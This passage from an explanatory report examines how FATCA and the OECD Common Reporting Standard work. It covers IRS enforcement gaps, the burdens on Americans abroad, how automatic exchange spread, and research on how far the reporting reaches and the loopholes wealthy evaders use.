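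Some US taxpayer numbers were missing because customers had never had one or would not give it, or because their bank's country did not require banks to collect it. For 2017 to 2019, the IRS agreed not to find certain Model 1 banks seriously noncompliant solely because numbers were missing for existing accounts, if the banks reported birth dates, asked customers for the numbers each year and searched their own records for them. For later years, it offered codes that banks could use to explain why a number was missing. TIGTA worried that the codes would let the gaps continue.

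The remaining data had errors too. Between January 2015 and May 2021, 45 percent of account records failed at least one validity check, although some were duplicates that needed no correction. The IRS could not give TIGTA accurate account balances because of currency conversion mistakes and misplaced decimal points. Taxpayers' own reports were also hard to match to the banks' records. American taxpayers whose foreign assets exceed certain thresholds must report them on Form 8938, but they do not have to give the bank's identification number. Fewer than 3 percent of the forms for 2016 to 2019 included a valid one.

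GAO concluded in 2019 that data problems and the lack of a comprehensive plan had limited the IRS's use of the reports. The IRS had drawn up such a plan in 2016, listing 31 capabilities it wanted to build. It delivered seven before abandoning the plan, which it blamed on a lack of money. IRS officials said they had moved to campaigns aimed at particular problems and that a new plan would take resources from enforcement.

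Congress's tax estimators expected FATCA to bring in $8.7 billion between 2010 and 2020. TIGTA found that the IRS spent about $574 million on it over that period and could identify about $14 million in related assessments from its examinations. By the end of fiscal 2024, spending had reached almost $683 million. Payers also withheld more than $4 billion from non-participating institutions between 2014 and 2022, but this was a penalty for not participating, not evaded tax recovered from Americans. Part of it might have been due under the older withholding rules anyway.

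The 2026 audit followed the taxpayers the IRS most wanted to catch. An IRS campaign had compared bank reports with tax filings for 2019 to 2021 and flagged 1,609 taxpayers with large foreign balances who had apparently not filed Form 8938. Staff removed 447 cases because of data problems and found that 757 people had reported their accounts on another form, which left 405 taxpayers.

The campaign referred 164 of them for possible examination, and the IRS examined 12. It assessed $39.7 million in additional tax and $80,000 in penalties on five of those taxpayers. The other 241 people received letters, most of which did not require a reply. Thirty-four of them filed amended returns, which added nearly $1.4 million in tax. Nobody in the letter group paid the basic $10,000 penalty for not filing the form.

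TIGTA described the 405 as egregious nonfilers. Their balances added up to nearly $6.2 trillion, but nearly $6 trillion of that came from three individuals, whose balances are almost certainly errors. The averages TIGTA calculated without those three, $1.3 billion in the group referred for examination and $377 million in the letter group, may still contain smaller mistakes. Most of the 12 examinations ended without a change, but the five that produced assessments averaged about $7.9 million in tax, so the IRS probably gave up a good deal of money by examining so few.

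The penalty would be a weak threat to such people even if the IRS imposed it every time. It starts at $10,000 and can rise to $60,000 if a taxpayer ignores a notice, but $60,000 is less than 0.02% of a $377 million balance. The prospect of an examination is a much stronger threat, because that is how the IRS finds unpaid tax and can impose larger penalties.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS add nonfiling penalties to the campaign, assess additional groups and sources of data, and measure what FATCA achieves. The IRS partly accepted the second recommendation and rejected the other two, saying that it already considered penalties during examinations and treated FATCA data like other third-party reports. Campaign officials blamed limited resources and competing priorities for the small number of examinations. The division responsible for the campaign lost 742 revenue agents in fiscal 2025, so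 a large increase in examinations is unlikely.

The IRS's defence that FATCA deters evasion has some merit. Bank reports can encourage people to declare income without the IRS opening a case, as the Danish and Chilean experiments on domestic taxes suggest. Counting penalties would miss that effect, so changes in offshore deposits are a better test. But the IRS could not give TIGTA measurable evidence of deterrence. Third-party reporting works best when customers believe that someone will compare the reports with their returns, and the 2026 findings gave the wealthiest nonfilers reason to doubt that.

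### Americans who lost their accounts

Complying with FATCA also burdened people who were not hiding anything. An American who has lived in Canada for 30 years needs a local account to receive a salary and pay rent. That account may count as a foreign account of a US taxpayer, so the bank has to identify its owner and may have to report the account.

GAO interviewed people and held focus groups in Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. People in four of the five countries said banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. One person had lost business and personal accounts and had to find a local resident to co-sign for a new one. Tax practitioners and banking associations said some banks earned too little from Americans to justify the expense and risk of serving them, and smaller institutions were more likely to turn them away. One participant said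 banks in his country would accept an American who had more than $500,000. Banks therefore had the least reason to keep Americans with ordinary accounts, who were also less likely to be the wealthy evaders Congress had in mind.

Some employers avoided Americans as well. People told GAO that companies and churches had declined to hire or promote Americans to avoid exposing their own finances. A US citizen with signing authority over an organisation's account, and a financial interest in it, may have to report the account to the IRS. GAO spoke to more than 20 Americans abroad and warned that its interviews could not show how common these experiences were.

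The number of Americans renouncing their citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016. Embassy records and interviews named FATCA as a reason in some cases, but the State Department did not collect data on people's motives, so nobody can say how much of the increase FATCA caused. Another problem was that a bank might demand a Social Security number before opening an account, and some people born in the United States had left as small children and never received one. Getting one from abroad could require documents from the United States and a trip to an embassy, and the card might take three to six months to arrive after approval.

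Before GAO reported, the Treasury had given certain low-risk local banks lighter duties on condition that they did not discriminate against Americans. Embassies had offered guidance, and officials had arranged for Swiss institutions to provide more services. Tax practitioners, advocacy groups and Treasury officials told GAO that banks were more willing to accept Americans than in 2010, although problems remained.

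GAO asked the Treasury to lead a joint effort on access to accounts, jobs and Social Security numbers. The Treasury replied that it was not the right agency to lead on these issues, but that it would work with other agencies and help answer people's questions. It still convened a meeting with the IRS, the State Department and the Social Security Administration in January 2022, and the agencies agreed to meet quarterly. They also produced joint guidance on taxes, renouncing citizenship and Social Security numbers.

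The status notes for GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) count those steps as meeting GAO's request. According to the notes, Treasury and IRS officials described limits on the relief they could offer but did not say that banks would reopen accounts. Congress had not merged the overlapping reports by February 2026. Many Americans abroad therefore report the same accounts twice, once to the IRS and once to the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, and their banks report them a third time.

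## How did bank reporting spread to more than 100 jurisdictions?

Before FATCA, governments shared most tax information only on request. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, leaders of the G20 group of the largest economies threatened tax havens with sanctions at a meeting in London. The OECD graded countries by how many agreements to share tax information they had signed, and a country needed 12 to reach the top grade. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. But like the treaties the IRS had relied on, these agreements generally covered only requests about particular taxpayers.

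The European Union had gone further in 2005, when its Savings Directive made most member states report the interest that their banks paid to individuals living elsewhere in the EU. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg, which had strict bank secrecy, were temporarily allowed to have their banks withhold tax from the interest instead of reporting the customer. The rate started at 15 percent and reached 35 percent in 2011. If a German resident earned €4,000 of interest in Luxembourg in 2012, the bank withheld €1,400, Luxembourg kept a quarter of that, and Germany received €1,050 without learning whose money it was or whether the deposit came from undeclared business profits.

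The exemption was supposed to last until Switzerland and several other non-members met an agreed standard for sharing information on request, so each holdout could wait for the others. Meanwhile, Switzerland promoted anonymous withholding as a permanent alternative to reporting. Its withholding agreements with Austria and the United Kingdom took effect in January 2013. Germany's upper house had rejected a similar agreement a few weeks earlier, largely because evaders would have stayed anonymous.

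FATCA weakened the case for bank secrecy. In 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom worked out the first Model 1 agreement with the United States. Their banks needed new software, forms and staff to report Americans. With these in place, reporting other foreigners cost much less, because banks identify French and US residents in much the same way, by checking addresses and asking for signed declarations. Governments were already changing their secrecy laws for FATCA, and banks had reason to prefer one common standard to dozens of national copies of FATCA, each with its own forms.

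Under EU law, from 2013, a member state that cooperated more closely with a non-EU country also could not refuse the same cooperation to another member that asked for it. If Luxembourg reported Americans' accounts to the United States, Germany could demand the same kind of information about its own taxpayers.

In April 2013 Luxembourg said it would give up withholding from 2015, and G20 finance ministers backed automatic exchange of information (AEOI) as the expected new standard. In September G20 leaders asked for a single global version from the OECD, which published the CRS in February 2014. That year around 100 jurisdictions committed to begin exchanging data in 2017 or 2018, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). They committed through the Global Forum, a body of more than 170 member jurisdictions that monitors tax transparency. It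 asked every member to commit except developing countries without a financial centre. The OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings* explains that those countries had less capacity and posed less risk of drawing money away from the others.

### What a bank reports, and to whom

Suppose a woman who lives in Brazil opens an account in Dublin. She must sign a declaration stating where she is resident for tax and giving her taxpayer number. The bank checks this against her identity documents and any other information it holds about her. For accounts opened before the rules took effect, the bank searches its records much as it would under FATCA, but it looks for signs of foreign residence rather than US citizenship, and small personal accounts have no general exemption.

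When a company holds an account, the bank must also establish how the company earns its income, as Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*. The bank reports an active business, such as a consulting firm, under its own name. If the company mainly collects interest and dividends, the bank must also find out who controls it and where they live. The bank must generally do the same for a professionally managed investment company in a country outside the CRS, so a customer cannot avoid being reported simply by using one to hold an account at a participating bank.

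Fund managers, trust companies and other firms that look after investments also have to report. A jurisdiction typically has about ten times as many reporting institutions as ordinary banks.

The Dublin bank reports to the Irish tax authority, not to Brazil. The report gives the customer's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, the account balance and the income paid during the year. Irish reports for 2026 are due on 30 June 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Tax Agency Updates Filing Guidelines for DAC2-CRS Reporting* (2025). Tax authorities then send the data to their partners by 30 September through a common encrypted system that the Global Forum manages. So Brazil would learn in September 2027 what the woman had in the account at the end of 2026, and could compare it with her tax return.

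As under FATCA's Model 1 agreements, the bank answers only to its own government, so the quality of Brazil's data depends on how well Ireland supervises Irish banks. Supervisors also have to distinguish banks with nothing to report from banks breaking the rules. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) found that 80 percent of jurisdictions required some form of registration for all reporting institutions, and 64 percent required institutions with nothing to report to say so each year.

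### Matching partners and protecting the data

Nearly all of the 116 participating jurisdictions use one multilateral tax convention and one technical agreement under it. A separate treaty for each pair would require 6,670 treaties. Each government files a list of the partners it wants, and an exchange relationship begins when two governments have listed each other.

The 2009 rule had let havens choose their 12 partners. If they could also choose their partners for bank reporting, they could accept only those whose residents kept no money there. The Global Forum therefore requires each jurisdiction to exchange with every "interested appropriate partner", meaning any that wants its data and meets the standards for keeping it confidential.

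The networks still took years to grow. Switzerland sent data to 36 partners in 2018 and 83 in 2025, and Türkiye went from one partner in 2018 and 2019 to 86 in 2025. Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain had the most partners in 2025, with 90 each. Some jurisdictions with no income tax, such as the Cayman Islands, send data but have chosen not to receive any, because they have nothing to check it against.

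Experts assess a country's legal protections and computer security before and after it starts receiving data. A country with serious weaknesses must fix them or go without the data. In 2019 hackers stole the tax records of millions of Bulgarians, and Switzerland withheld its data from Bulgaria that year. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 but suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards. Governments that exchanged data on AI developers would need similar assessments, since rivals would pay well to know what a developer was training.

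### Pressure without a 30 percent penalty

Unlike FATCA, the CRS does not tax the income of banks that stay out. Many governments joined because they wanted data about their own residents. A jurisdiction with no income tax did not need that data, and it might lose customers by taking part, so other governments had to pressure it to join.

They do this partly through peer review, in which tax officials from participating countries examine one another's laws and practice. By late 2025 they had assessed the laws of 118 jurisdictions and found 114 fully or substantially in line with the standard. Reviewers had made 966 recommendations, and governments had dealt with 735 of them.

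Enforcement was weaker than the laws. The Global Forum reviewed how 108 jurisdictions applied the rules in practice and rated 68 "on track", 19 "partially compliant" and 21 "non-compliant". The Bahamas and Belize were rated non-compliant despite receiving full marks for their laws. Panama and the Seychelles were also rated non-compliant. These governments had typically checked that banks filed reports but had done little to check whether the reports were true. Most of the ratings date from 2022, and six of the 21 non-compliant jurisdictions have since closed the legal gaps behind their rating.

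A second round covers 99 jurisdictions, with results due in 2026. Unlike in the first, assessors visit each jurisdiction for several days to meet officials and financial firms. They had made 91 of these visits by late 2025. Governments have also stepped up their own checks. In one jurisdiction, auditors sample accounts from a full list of those at an institution and inspect the supporting documents. They found accounts that firms had wrongly left out and others with no customer declaration. Since 2022, governments have carried out more than 2,400 such in-depth reviews. These and other checks identified about 700 institutions that were substantially failing to comply.

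A bad rating carries no fine, but it can help put a country on a list of uncooperative jurisdictions. In 2016 the G20 asked the OECD for criteria for such a list. Countries had to pass two of three tests, on exchange of information on request, automatic exchange and the multilateral convention, so a country could reject the CRS and still pass. When the OECD reported in 2017, only Trinidad and Tobago failed.

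The EU published its own, longer list that December, of 17 jurisdictions including Panama, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It has updated the list regularly since. Member states agreed that from 2021 they would apply at least one tax measure against listed jurisdictions, such as refusing companies a deduction for payments made there.

Blacklisting can hurt a country much more than governments intend because of how banks respond. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes the names of countries that fall short but calls for countermeasures against only a few of them. International banks treat a listing as a warning, so they may examine payments from the country more closely, charge more for credit or stop dealing with its banks. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to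 Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line with the Task Force's rules, and she attributed this largely to market pressure.

Such pressure falls on a whole country. Under FATCA, a foreign bank could often protect itself by registering. A bank in a listed country suffers however careful it is, so it has a reason to lobby its government.

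Tax lists probably have less of this effect. A bank risks ruinous fines for handling terrorists' money, but usually much less for dealing with a country on a tax list. Trinidad and Tobago was on both kinds of list. The task force listed it in late 2017 and removed it in early 2020 after reforms. In late 2025 it was still on the EU's tax list and had not sent any CRS data, seven years after its promised start. This is only one case, and the two bodies wanted different reforms, but it fits the view that banks respond more strongly to the risk of money laundering.

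### Who takes part, and who receives less

By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun automatic exchange and 13 more had committed to start by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). In 2024, jurisdictions exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, an average of about €76,000 each. In 2022, the totals were 123 million accounts and almost €12 trillion. The number of accounts grew by 39 percent but their value by only about 8 percent, perhaps because many of the added accounts were small, although market prices also affect the value.

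The Global Forum also looks for places where money could move to avoid reporting, and asks them to join even if they were originally exempt. It identified Morocco as one such place in 2025 and expects it to begin exchanging by 2028. Jordan and Montenegro, which promised to start in 2023, had not done so by late 2025. Lebanon has sent nothing since 2021, and the OECD has had no figures from Russia since that year.

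The United States is the most important country that has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. In its reciprocal FATCA agreements, it told partner governments that it would seek to exchange equivalent information, but this was a political commitment, and Congress has not passed the necessary law. It sends some partners information about interest and US dividends paid to their residents, but not account balances or the names of people who control companies. Many foreigners keep money in American banks. When the Treasury required those banks to report interest paid to residents of certain countries, bankers' associations in Florida and Texas sued, arguing that depositors would leave. No other government could threaten the United States the way the United States had threatened foreign banks. The EU's first tax blacklist included American Samoa and Guam, but the EU has never listed the United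 States itself.

Poorer countries get less from the system, partly because many have not joined. Developing countries make up 54 of the 129 jurisdictions committed to the CRS, and 41 of those 54 have started, according to the OECD's *Global Forum’s tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that developing countries received information on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion in 2024. That was 31 percent of the accounts but about a fifth of the money.

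A major obstacle is that countries generally have to send data to receive it. Before Uganda could learn about its residents' accounts in Europe, it needed a law, a secure computer system and a way to make Ugandan banks look for European customers, even if those customers kept little money in Uganda. It also had to pass the confidentiality review. Uganda began exchanging data in 2025 with 39 partners, fewer than half as many as Ireland. Campaigners have proposed letting poor countries receive data for a few years before they have to send any.

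Developing countries that take part benefit. They sent 21 million account records, covering €440 billion, and received far more data than that. They also accounted for 70 percent of the €4 billion in extra revenue that governments attributed to tax transparency in 2024.

### Electronic money and crypto-assets

The original CRS was written for banks and investment firms. It was unclear whether anyone had to report when customers kept money in a payment app or bought crypto-assets through an exchange that did not count as a financial institution.

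The OECD amended the CRS in 2023 to include electronic money explicitly. Institutions must also report whether they have a valid declaration from the customer and whether an account has joint owners. At present, a €100,000 account with two owners can look like €200,000 because the bank reports the full balance for each owner. The first exchanges under the amended rules are due in 2027. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to meet that date and 40 will take one to three years longer.

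The OECD wrote a separate standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), for crypto-assets. It works like the CRS but applies to exchanges, brokers and others that trade for customers. They must determine where each customer is resident for tax and report to their own tax authority, which passes the data on. The reports give yearly totals of what the customer bought, sold and transferred in each crypto-asset, but not the balance held. Tax authorities mostly need to know about sales, because gains usually become taxable on sale.

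By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. The identity-checking company Sumsub (2026) reports that firms had to start collecting data on 1 January 2026 in jurisdictions that plan to exchange it in 2027, and that 27 other jurisdictions will begin exchanging in 2028. Canada and Mexico are in the 2028 group, although in June the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed them for 2027.

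The United States plans to join the OECD's crypto reporting framework, CARF, and start exchanging data in 2029. The Treasury sent draft rules to the White House for review in November 2025, according to Forbes' *Offshore crypto IRS steps closer to automatic reporting under OECD CARF* (2025). The United States would then send data on foreigners' accounts at American crypto firms but remain outside the standard for bank accounts. It would also receive data on Americans who use foreign crypto exchanges, which FATCA does not reliably provide.

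The hardest cases are trading platforms that run as software, with no company holding the customers' money. CARF requires a report from anyone who exercises "control or sufficient influence over" such a platform. A White House working group recommended that the American rules add no reporting duties for these decentralised transactions. The Tax Adviser says this appears to conflict with CARF. Even under CARF, a platform that nobody controls would have no intermediary to report.

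## How complete is tax reporting, and how do people escape it?

The 2024 total of 171 million reported accounts doesn't show how much money banks left out or whether the accounts' owners paid tax on them. Evaders don't answer surveys, so economists have estimated both from banking statistics, wire transfers, leaked files and tax returns.

### Deposits in tax havens

Most early studies used figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on how much each country's residents keep in banks abroad. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) compared deposits in tax havens with deposits in other countries between late 2014 and late 2017, before and after each place passed its CRS law. It needed the other countries for comparison because deposits everywhere move with interest rates and exchange rates. If, for example,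 foreigners' deposits rose by 8 percent in ordinary countries and fell by 5 percent in havens, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of about 12 percent.

They found that deposits in havens fell by 11.9 percent relative to other countries, or about $46 billion for depositors from EU and OECD countries. Excluding EU members, which the Savings Directive had already affected, the fall was 27.9 percent. Deposits in the United States, which had not joined, rose by 10.9 percent relative to other non-havens, or about $60 billion. The increase was larger than the havens' loss, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere.

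*Hidden Treasures* (2019), a study for the International Monetary Fund, covered a much longer period, 1995 to 2018, and deposits in 39 countries. An agreement to share tax information may deter evaders, but the treaty that contains it may also attract ordinary business deposits. To separate these effects, Beer, Coelho and Leduc subtracted the change in deposits in non-haven countries after such agreements from the change in havens. Automatic exchange reduced deposits in offshore centres by about 25 percent. The estimated reduction from agreements to share information on request was 8 to 12 percent, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

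Even the early effect of exchanging information on request faded. Menkhoff and Miethe studied why in a 2019 paper, summarised in *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2021). Money moving to other havens could not explain all of the decline, and there was no sign that owners had begun to declare what they had. Menkhoff and Miethe suspected that evaders had found new ways to hide their ownership. A shell company would be an obvious one, since a tax office's right to ask about Mr Hansen is of little use if the account belongs to a Panamanian company it has never heard of.

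Bénétrix and colleagues used data up to the end of 2019 that separate households from companies. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5 percent after automatic exchange and stayed down. Deposits by all customers other than banks fell by only 12.5 percent, because companies hardly reacted. Households held about 35 percent of the money that foreign non-bank customers kept in those havens, so the fall in their deposits alone would lower the total by about 10 percent, close to the 12.5 percent observed.

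### Why a fall in deposits is not the same as compliance

Suppose a Norwegian has an undeclared $1 million in a Swiss bank. Recorded Norwegian deposits in Switzerland fall by $1 million if she brings the money home and starts paying tax on it, but also if she sends it to Miami, buys a flat in London, or transfers the account to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which the statistics then treat as the depositor. If she declares the money and leaves it where it is, Norway collects more tax although deposits do not change. The deposit statistics also omit shares and bonds.

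Norway's own records are more informative because they show, for each transfer into the country, where the foreign bank is and where the account's owner is. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) tracked transfers from 41 havens, focusing on accounts whose owner was in a different haven from the bank, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Panamanian company. Evaders had favoured such arrangements, and the CRS requires banks to identify the people behind them.

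Once havens with strict CRS enforcement began collecting data, transfers to Norway from accounts there rose by up to 73 percent. Transfers from havens with weak enforcement did not respond, although those havens had adopted the same standard.

Enforcement by the countries receiving the data made a difference too. Worldwide, deposits in havens fell by about 26 percent after the CRS took effect, and residents of countries with highly digitised tax authorities withdrew almost twice as much as residents of other countries. Enforcement was not assigned at random, so richer countries may differ in other ways that deter evaders. But the results held when Alstadsæter and colleagues excluded the countries with the highest GDP.

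### How much offshore wealth the reports cover

In 2022 governments exchanged information on accounts worth almost €12 trillion. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimates that households held $11.5 trillion in offshore financial centres that year. We can't conclude from these two figures that banks now report nearly all of this offshore wealth.

Boas and colleagues explain in their 2025 assessment for the Observatory why the two figures are not comparable. The €12 trillion includes some joint accounts more than once. It also includes trading companies' accounts and ordinary savings held outside financial centres, such as the account a student keeps after a year in Madrid.

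Researchers asked 34 governments for better figures, and many refused or never replied. Only five could give separate figures for the money that individuals held in financial centres, directly or through companies. The exchanged data covered 88 percent of estimated offshore wealth for the United Kingdom, 63 percent for Denmark and Spain, and 44 percent for Slovenia. Germany's total exceeded the estimate. The average was about 70 percent.

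Removing duplicates cut the Danish total by 41 percent, and Britain, Germany and Spain had not made that correction. If their totals shrank by the same percentage, average coverage would be 54 percent. The true figure could lie outside the range of 54 to 70 percent, because researchers estimate offshore wealth from gaps in international investment statistics.

Reports on accounts held by companies and other entities are the hardest for tax authorities to use. These accounts make up only 3 percent of all accounts but hold 48 percent of the money. Belgium could match 95 percent of all reports to a taxpayer but only 72 percent of those on entities. For Germany, the figures were 82 percent and 39 percent. There is no worldwide company number, and a foreign bank often does not know a company's number in its home country. In Denmark and the United Kingdom, only about 60 percent of the reports on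 shell companies' accounts named the person behind the company.

Banks fail to report some foreign accounts. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) identified about 20,000 Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts in both 2019 and 2020, and so must have had accounts at the end of 2019. The Danish authorities could match a bank report to only 48 percent of them. Poor matching explains part of this, since the authorities could match only 68 percent of all reports on individuals. But if every bank had reported, 68 percent of these people should have had a match. The shortfall implies that banks sent no report for about 30 percent of them, who held about 17 percent of the group's foreign money.

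### Whether people paid the tax

The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) puts the gains at more than €135 billion in tax, interest and penalties. To learn how much is still missing, researchers have to compare bank reports with tax returns, and only a few governments have let them.

In the most thorough study, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched about 650,000 account reports a year with the tax and wealth records of the whole Danish population. They also compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers, such as wages, from other people's accounts there. The two moved together until 2012. After G20 leaders backed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts grew by 150 percent relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1 percent.

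They estimate that, of the wealth Danes would have kept hidden abroad in their own names without the new system, owners brought about 40 percent home and began to declare another 20 percent. A further 10 percent or so became visible to the tax authority, but most of it was still untaxed. The headline reduction of about 70 percent in the offshore tax gap (range 56 to 95 percent) is therefore somewhat larger than the share on which people began to pay tax.

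Random audits also showed that reports from foreign banks deter evasion less than domestic reports do. Danes failed to declare at least 16 percent of the interest and dividends that foreign banks had reported, compared with less than 1 percent of the income that Danish firms report. The tax authority copies figures from domestic reports into people's returns, but it cannot simply do the same with foreign reports because they contain more mistakes, such as amounts in the wrong currency or reports on people who no longer live in Denmark.

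*Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026) found that about 45,000 households used a French disclosure programme for tax evaders between 2013 and 2017. They declared €32 billion in return for lower penalties and an understanding that they would not be prosecuted. Their later declarations closely matched the reports from foreign banks. The number of taxpayers reporting foreign financial income rose more than eightfold between 2012 and 2018. French courts were also convicting people whose names had leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank, so automatic exchange was not the only pressure on evaders.

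South Africa had less success. *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) linked reports on one million foreign accounts to tax returns and audits. Declared foreign income roughly doubled when the reports began to arrive, but the reports implied that people had about twice as much again.

The low risk of being caught helps explain the missing half. Failing to declare foreign income raised the chance of an audit correction by only about one percentage point on average, and by about five points for the largest sums. The tax authority did not compare bank reports with returns when choosing whom to audit. People who declared foreign income were more likely to be audited, probably because their returns looked more complicated.

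### Moving to another country

People who want to remain hidden have moved to another country, switched to another asset, taken on another identity, used an intermediary they control, or stayed below the reporting thresholds.

The simplest way to escape reporting is to move the money somewhere that does not report. Bénétrix and colleagues found that household deposits shifted towards havens outside the system. Beer and colleagues found that deposits from offshore centres into the United States rose after it signed its FATCA agreements. They suggest this happened because foreign banks no longer feared the 30 percent penalty, the United States sent back less information than it received, and it does not tax some of the interest it pays to foreigners.

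Pressure on havens to join the reporting system has largely stopped evaders from escaping it by moving their money to another haven. Moving money from Zurich to Singapore, for example, now gains them little. The United States is still the main exception.

### Buying something that banks do not report

The CRS covers financial assets but not property, precious metals or shares in unlisted companies. A bank reports a customer's €2 million fund, but if she sells the fund and buys a house, the house does not appear in later reports. Bomare and Le Guern Herry found that purchases of British property from tax havens rose after those havens came under the CRS.

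Since 2022, Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to name the people who own or control them. In December 2025, the OECD published a framework for countries to exchange information they already hold about foreigners' property. The framework is too new to have shown results, and it depends on governments having usable land registers.

Crypto-assets were another way to escape reporting. Denmark tried to close this gap by making domestic crypto platforms report their customers, and Boas and Barake studied the results for the EU Tax Observatory in *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (2025). More than 90 percent of investors still did not declare crypto income, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, and investors moved their trading to foreign platforms that did not report. CARF is meant to cover trading on foreign platforms from 2027.

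### Taking on another identity

Under the EU's Savings Directive, people escaped reporting by putting accounts in the names of offshore companies. The CRS requires banks to identify the people behind investment companies, and this evidently frightened many owners. Danes received about six times as much in 2019 as in 2012 from haven accounts whose owners were in another haven, after allowing for the trend in other transfers.

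People can still escape reporting by holding accounts through companies that do ordinary business, because the bank reports the company but not its owners. If a British resident owns a consulting firm in Luxembourg with an account in Jersey, Jersey reports the account to Luxembourg but not to Britain. If the firm is in Jersey too, nobody receives a report. The owner of an investment company therefore has reason to pass it off as a consulting firm, and bank staff have to decide from the papers on file whether it is one.

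People can also appear to live in another country by buying a residence permit or passport, which several governments sell to investors. A German with a Caribbean passport and a matching address may persuade a bank that she lives in the Caribbean. Langenmayr and Zyska (2023) found that deposits in tax havens grew after countries began selling citizenship. This suggests that some buyers used it this way, although deposit figures don't show which ones. In 2018 the OECD published a list of risky schemes and told banks to ask customers with papers from these schemes where else they had lived and paid tax. This helps only if bank staff ask and customers tell the truth.

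### Owning the intermediary

The most serious gap concerns who has to report. A bank does not have to report an account that belongs to another financial institution, because that institution is supposed to report its own customers. But the rules also treat many investment firms and trust companies, and the investment vehicles they manage, as financial institutions, and some of these have only a few owners. If a family controls the firm that must report the family's money, third-party reporting becomes self-reporting. Tax lawyers call this the "shell bank" loophole.

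*When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) measures how complete tax reporting is, using files a hacker took from a small Isle of Man bank. The files covered about 4,500 customers and included the reports the bank prepared for the authorities. Excluding trusts, the paper estimates that in 2018 the bank had no duty to report 81 percent of the money belonging to residents of participating countries. The duty fell on investment firms and similar entities instead.

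The bank had to cover 19 percent of the total, and its reports included half of that portion. Exemptions for companies accounted for another 32 percent of the portion, and the remaining 18 percent was missing although it seemed reportable. The bank itself therefore reported less than a tenth of the total (0.19 × 0.50 = 9.5 percent).

These figures come from one small bank with an unusual number of company clients, and the bank may have had information that the files did not contain. They also do not show that the 81 percent escaped reporting, because the investment firms may have reported it without the files showing this. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues found no sign in Denmark that a large amount of company-held wealth remained out of reach, but their data would also miss any account that a captive firm left out.

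The best-known case involved FATCA. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Robert Brockman, a Texas software executive, with hiding about $2 billion of income. Senate investigators later found that offshore entities linked to him had registered with the IRS as financial institutions, so his Swiss bank did not have to report them. Brockman pleaded not guilty and died in 2022, before his trial. A shell company can therefore avoid being reported by obtaining the registration number that banks rely on.

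Bomare and Collin propose that banks report every account they maintain, whoever owns it. Banks already collect most of the information this would require when they check for money laundering, and governments would have far fewer institutions to supervise. The 2023 amendments to the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) kept the exemption for accounts with certain owners.

### Staying below the thresholds

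Banks may ignore a company account that existed before the CRS took effect until it holds more than $250,000 at the end of a year. They also name only those owners who hold more than 25 percent of a company, so if four people own equal shares, the bank names none of them and may report a manager instead. Splitting shares among relatives can keep every owner at or below 25 percent.

People can also escape reporting by closing their accounts in time. In the Isle of Man files, companies with owners in participating countries were about 10 percent more likely than others to close their accounts after a reporting agreement was announced. Individuals at risk of being reported were about 3 percent more likely to close theirs three months before a reporting period began.

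The $250,000 exemption does not apply to new company accounts, so it matters less each year as old accounts close. The 25 percent rule applies to both old and new accounts.

### Making advisers report

Few people design these arrangements alone, so governments have tried making advisers report them. In 2018 the OECD published model rules requiring advisers to disclose schemes for avoiding the CRS or concealing who owns an offshore structure. The EU adopted a broader law the same year, DAC6, which requires accountants, lawyers, banks and others to report cross-border arrangements with certain warning signs, or "hallmarks" (Chambers, *International Tax 2026*, 2026). One hallmark covers arrangements that may undermine bank reporting. If professional secrecy prevents an adviser from reporting, the duty generally passes to another adviser or to the client.

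There is little public evidence that requiring advisers to report schemes has worked. The number of reports does not show how many advisers kept quiet, and an adviser who sells secrecy loses business by reporting. Only a few people know about each scheme, and Kleven, Kreiner and Saez expect collusion to survive under those conditions. Advisers in Dubai are outside the EU law. Lawyers have also resisted the reporting rules, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a requirement that lawyers bound by secrecy notify other advisers of their duty to report, because it interfered with confidential communication between lawyers and clients.

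### What near-universal turned out to mean

Tax reporting is close to universal by number of financial centres, since the United States is the only major one outside the CRS. It is also close to universal for accounts that people hold in their own names. The Isle of Man bank reported nearly all such accounts where it had a duty to.

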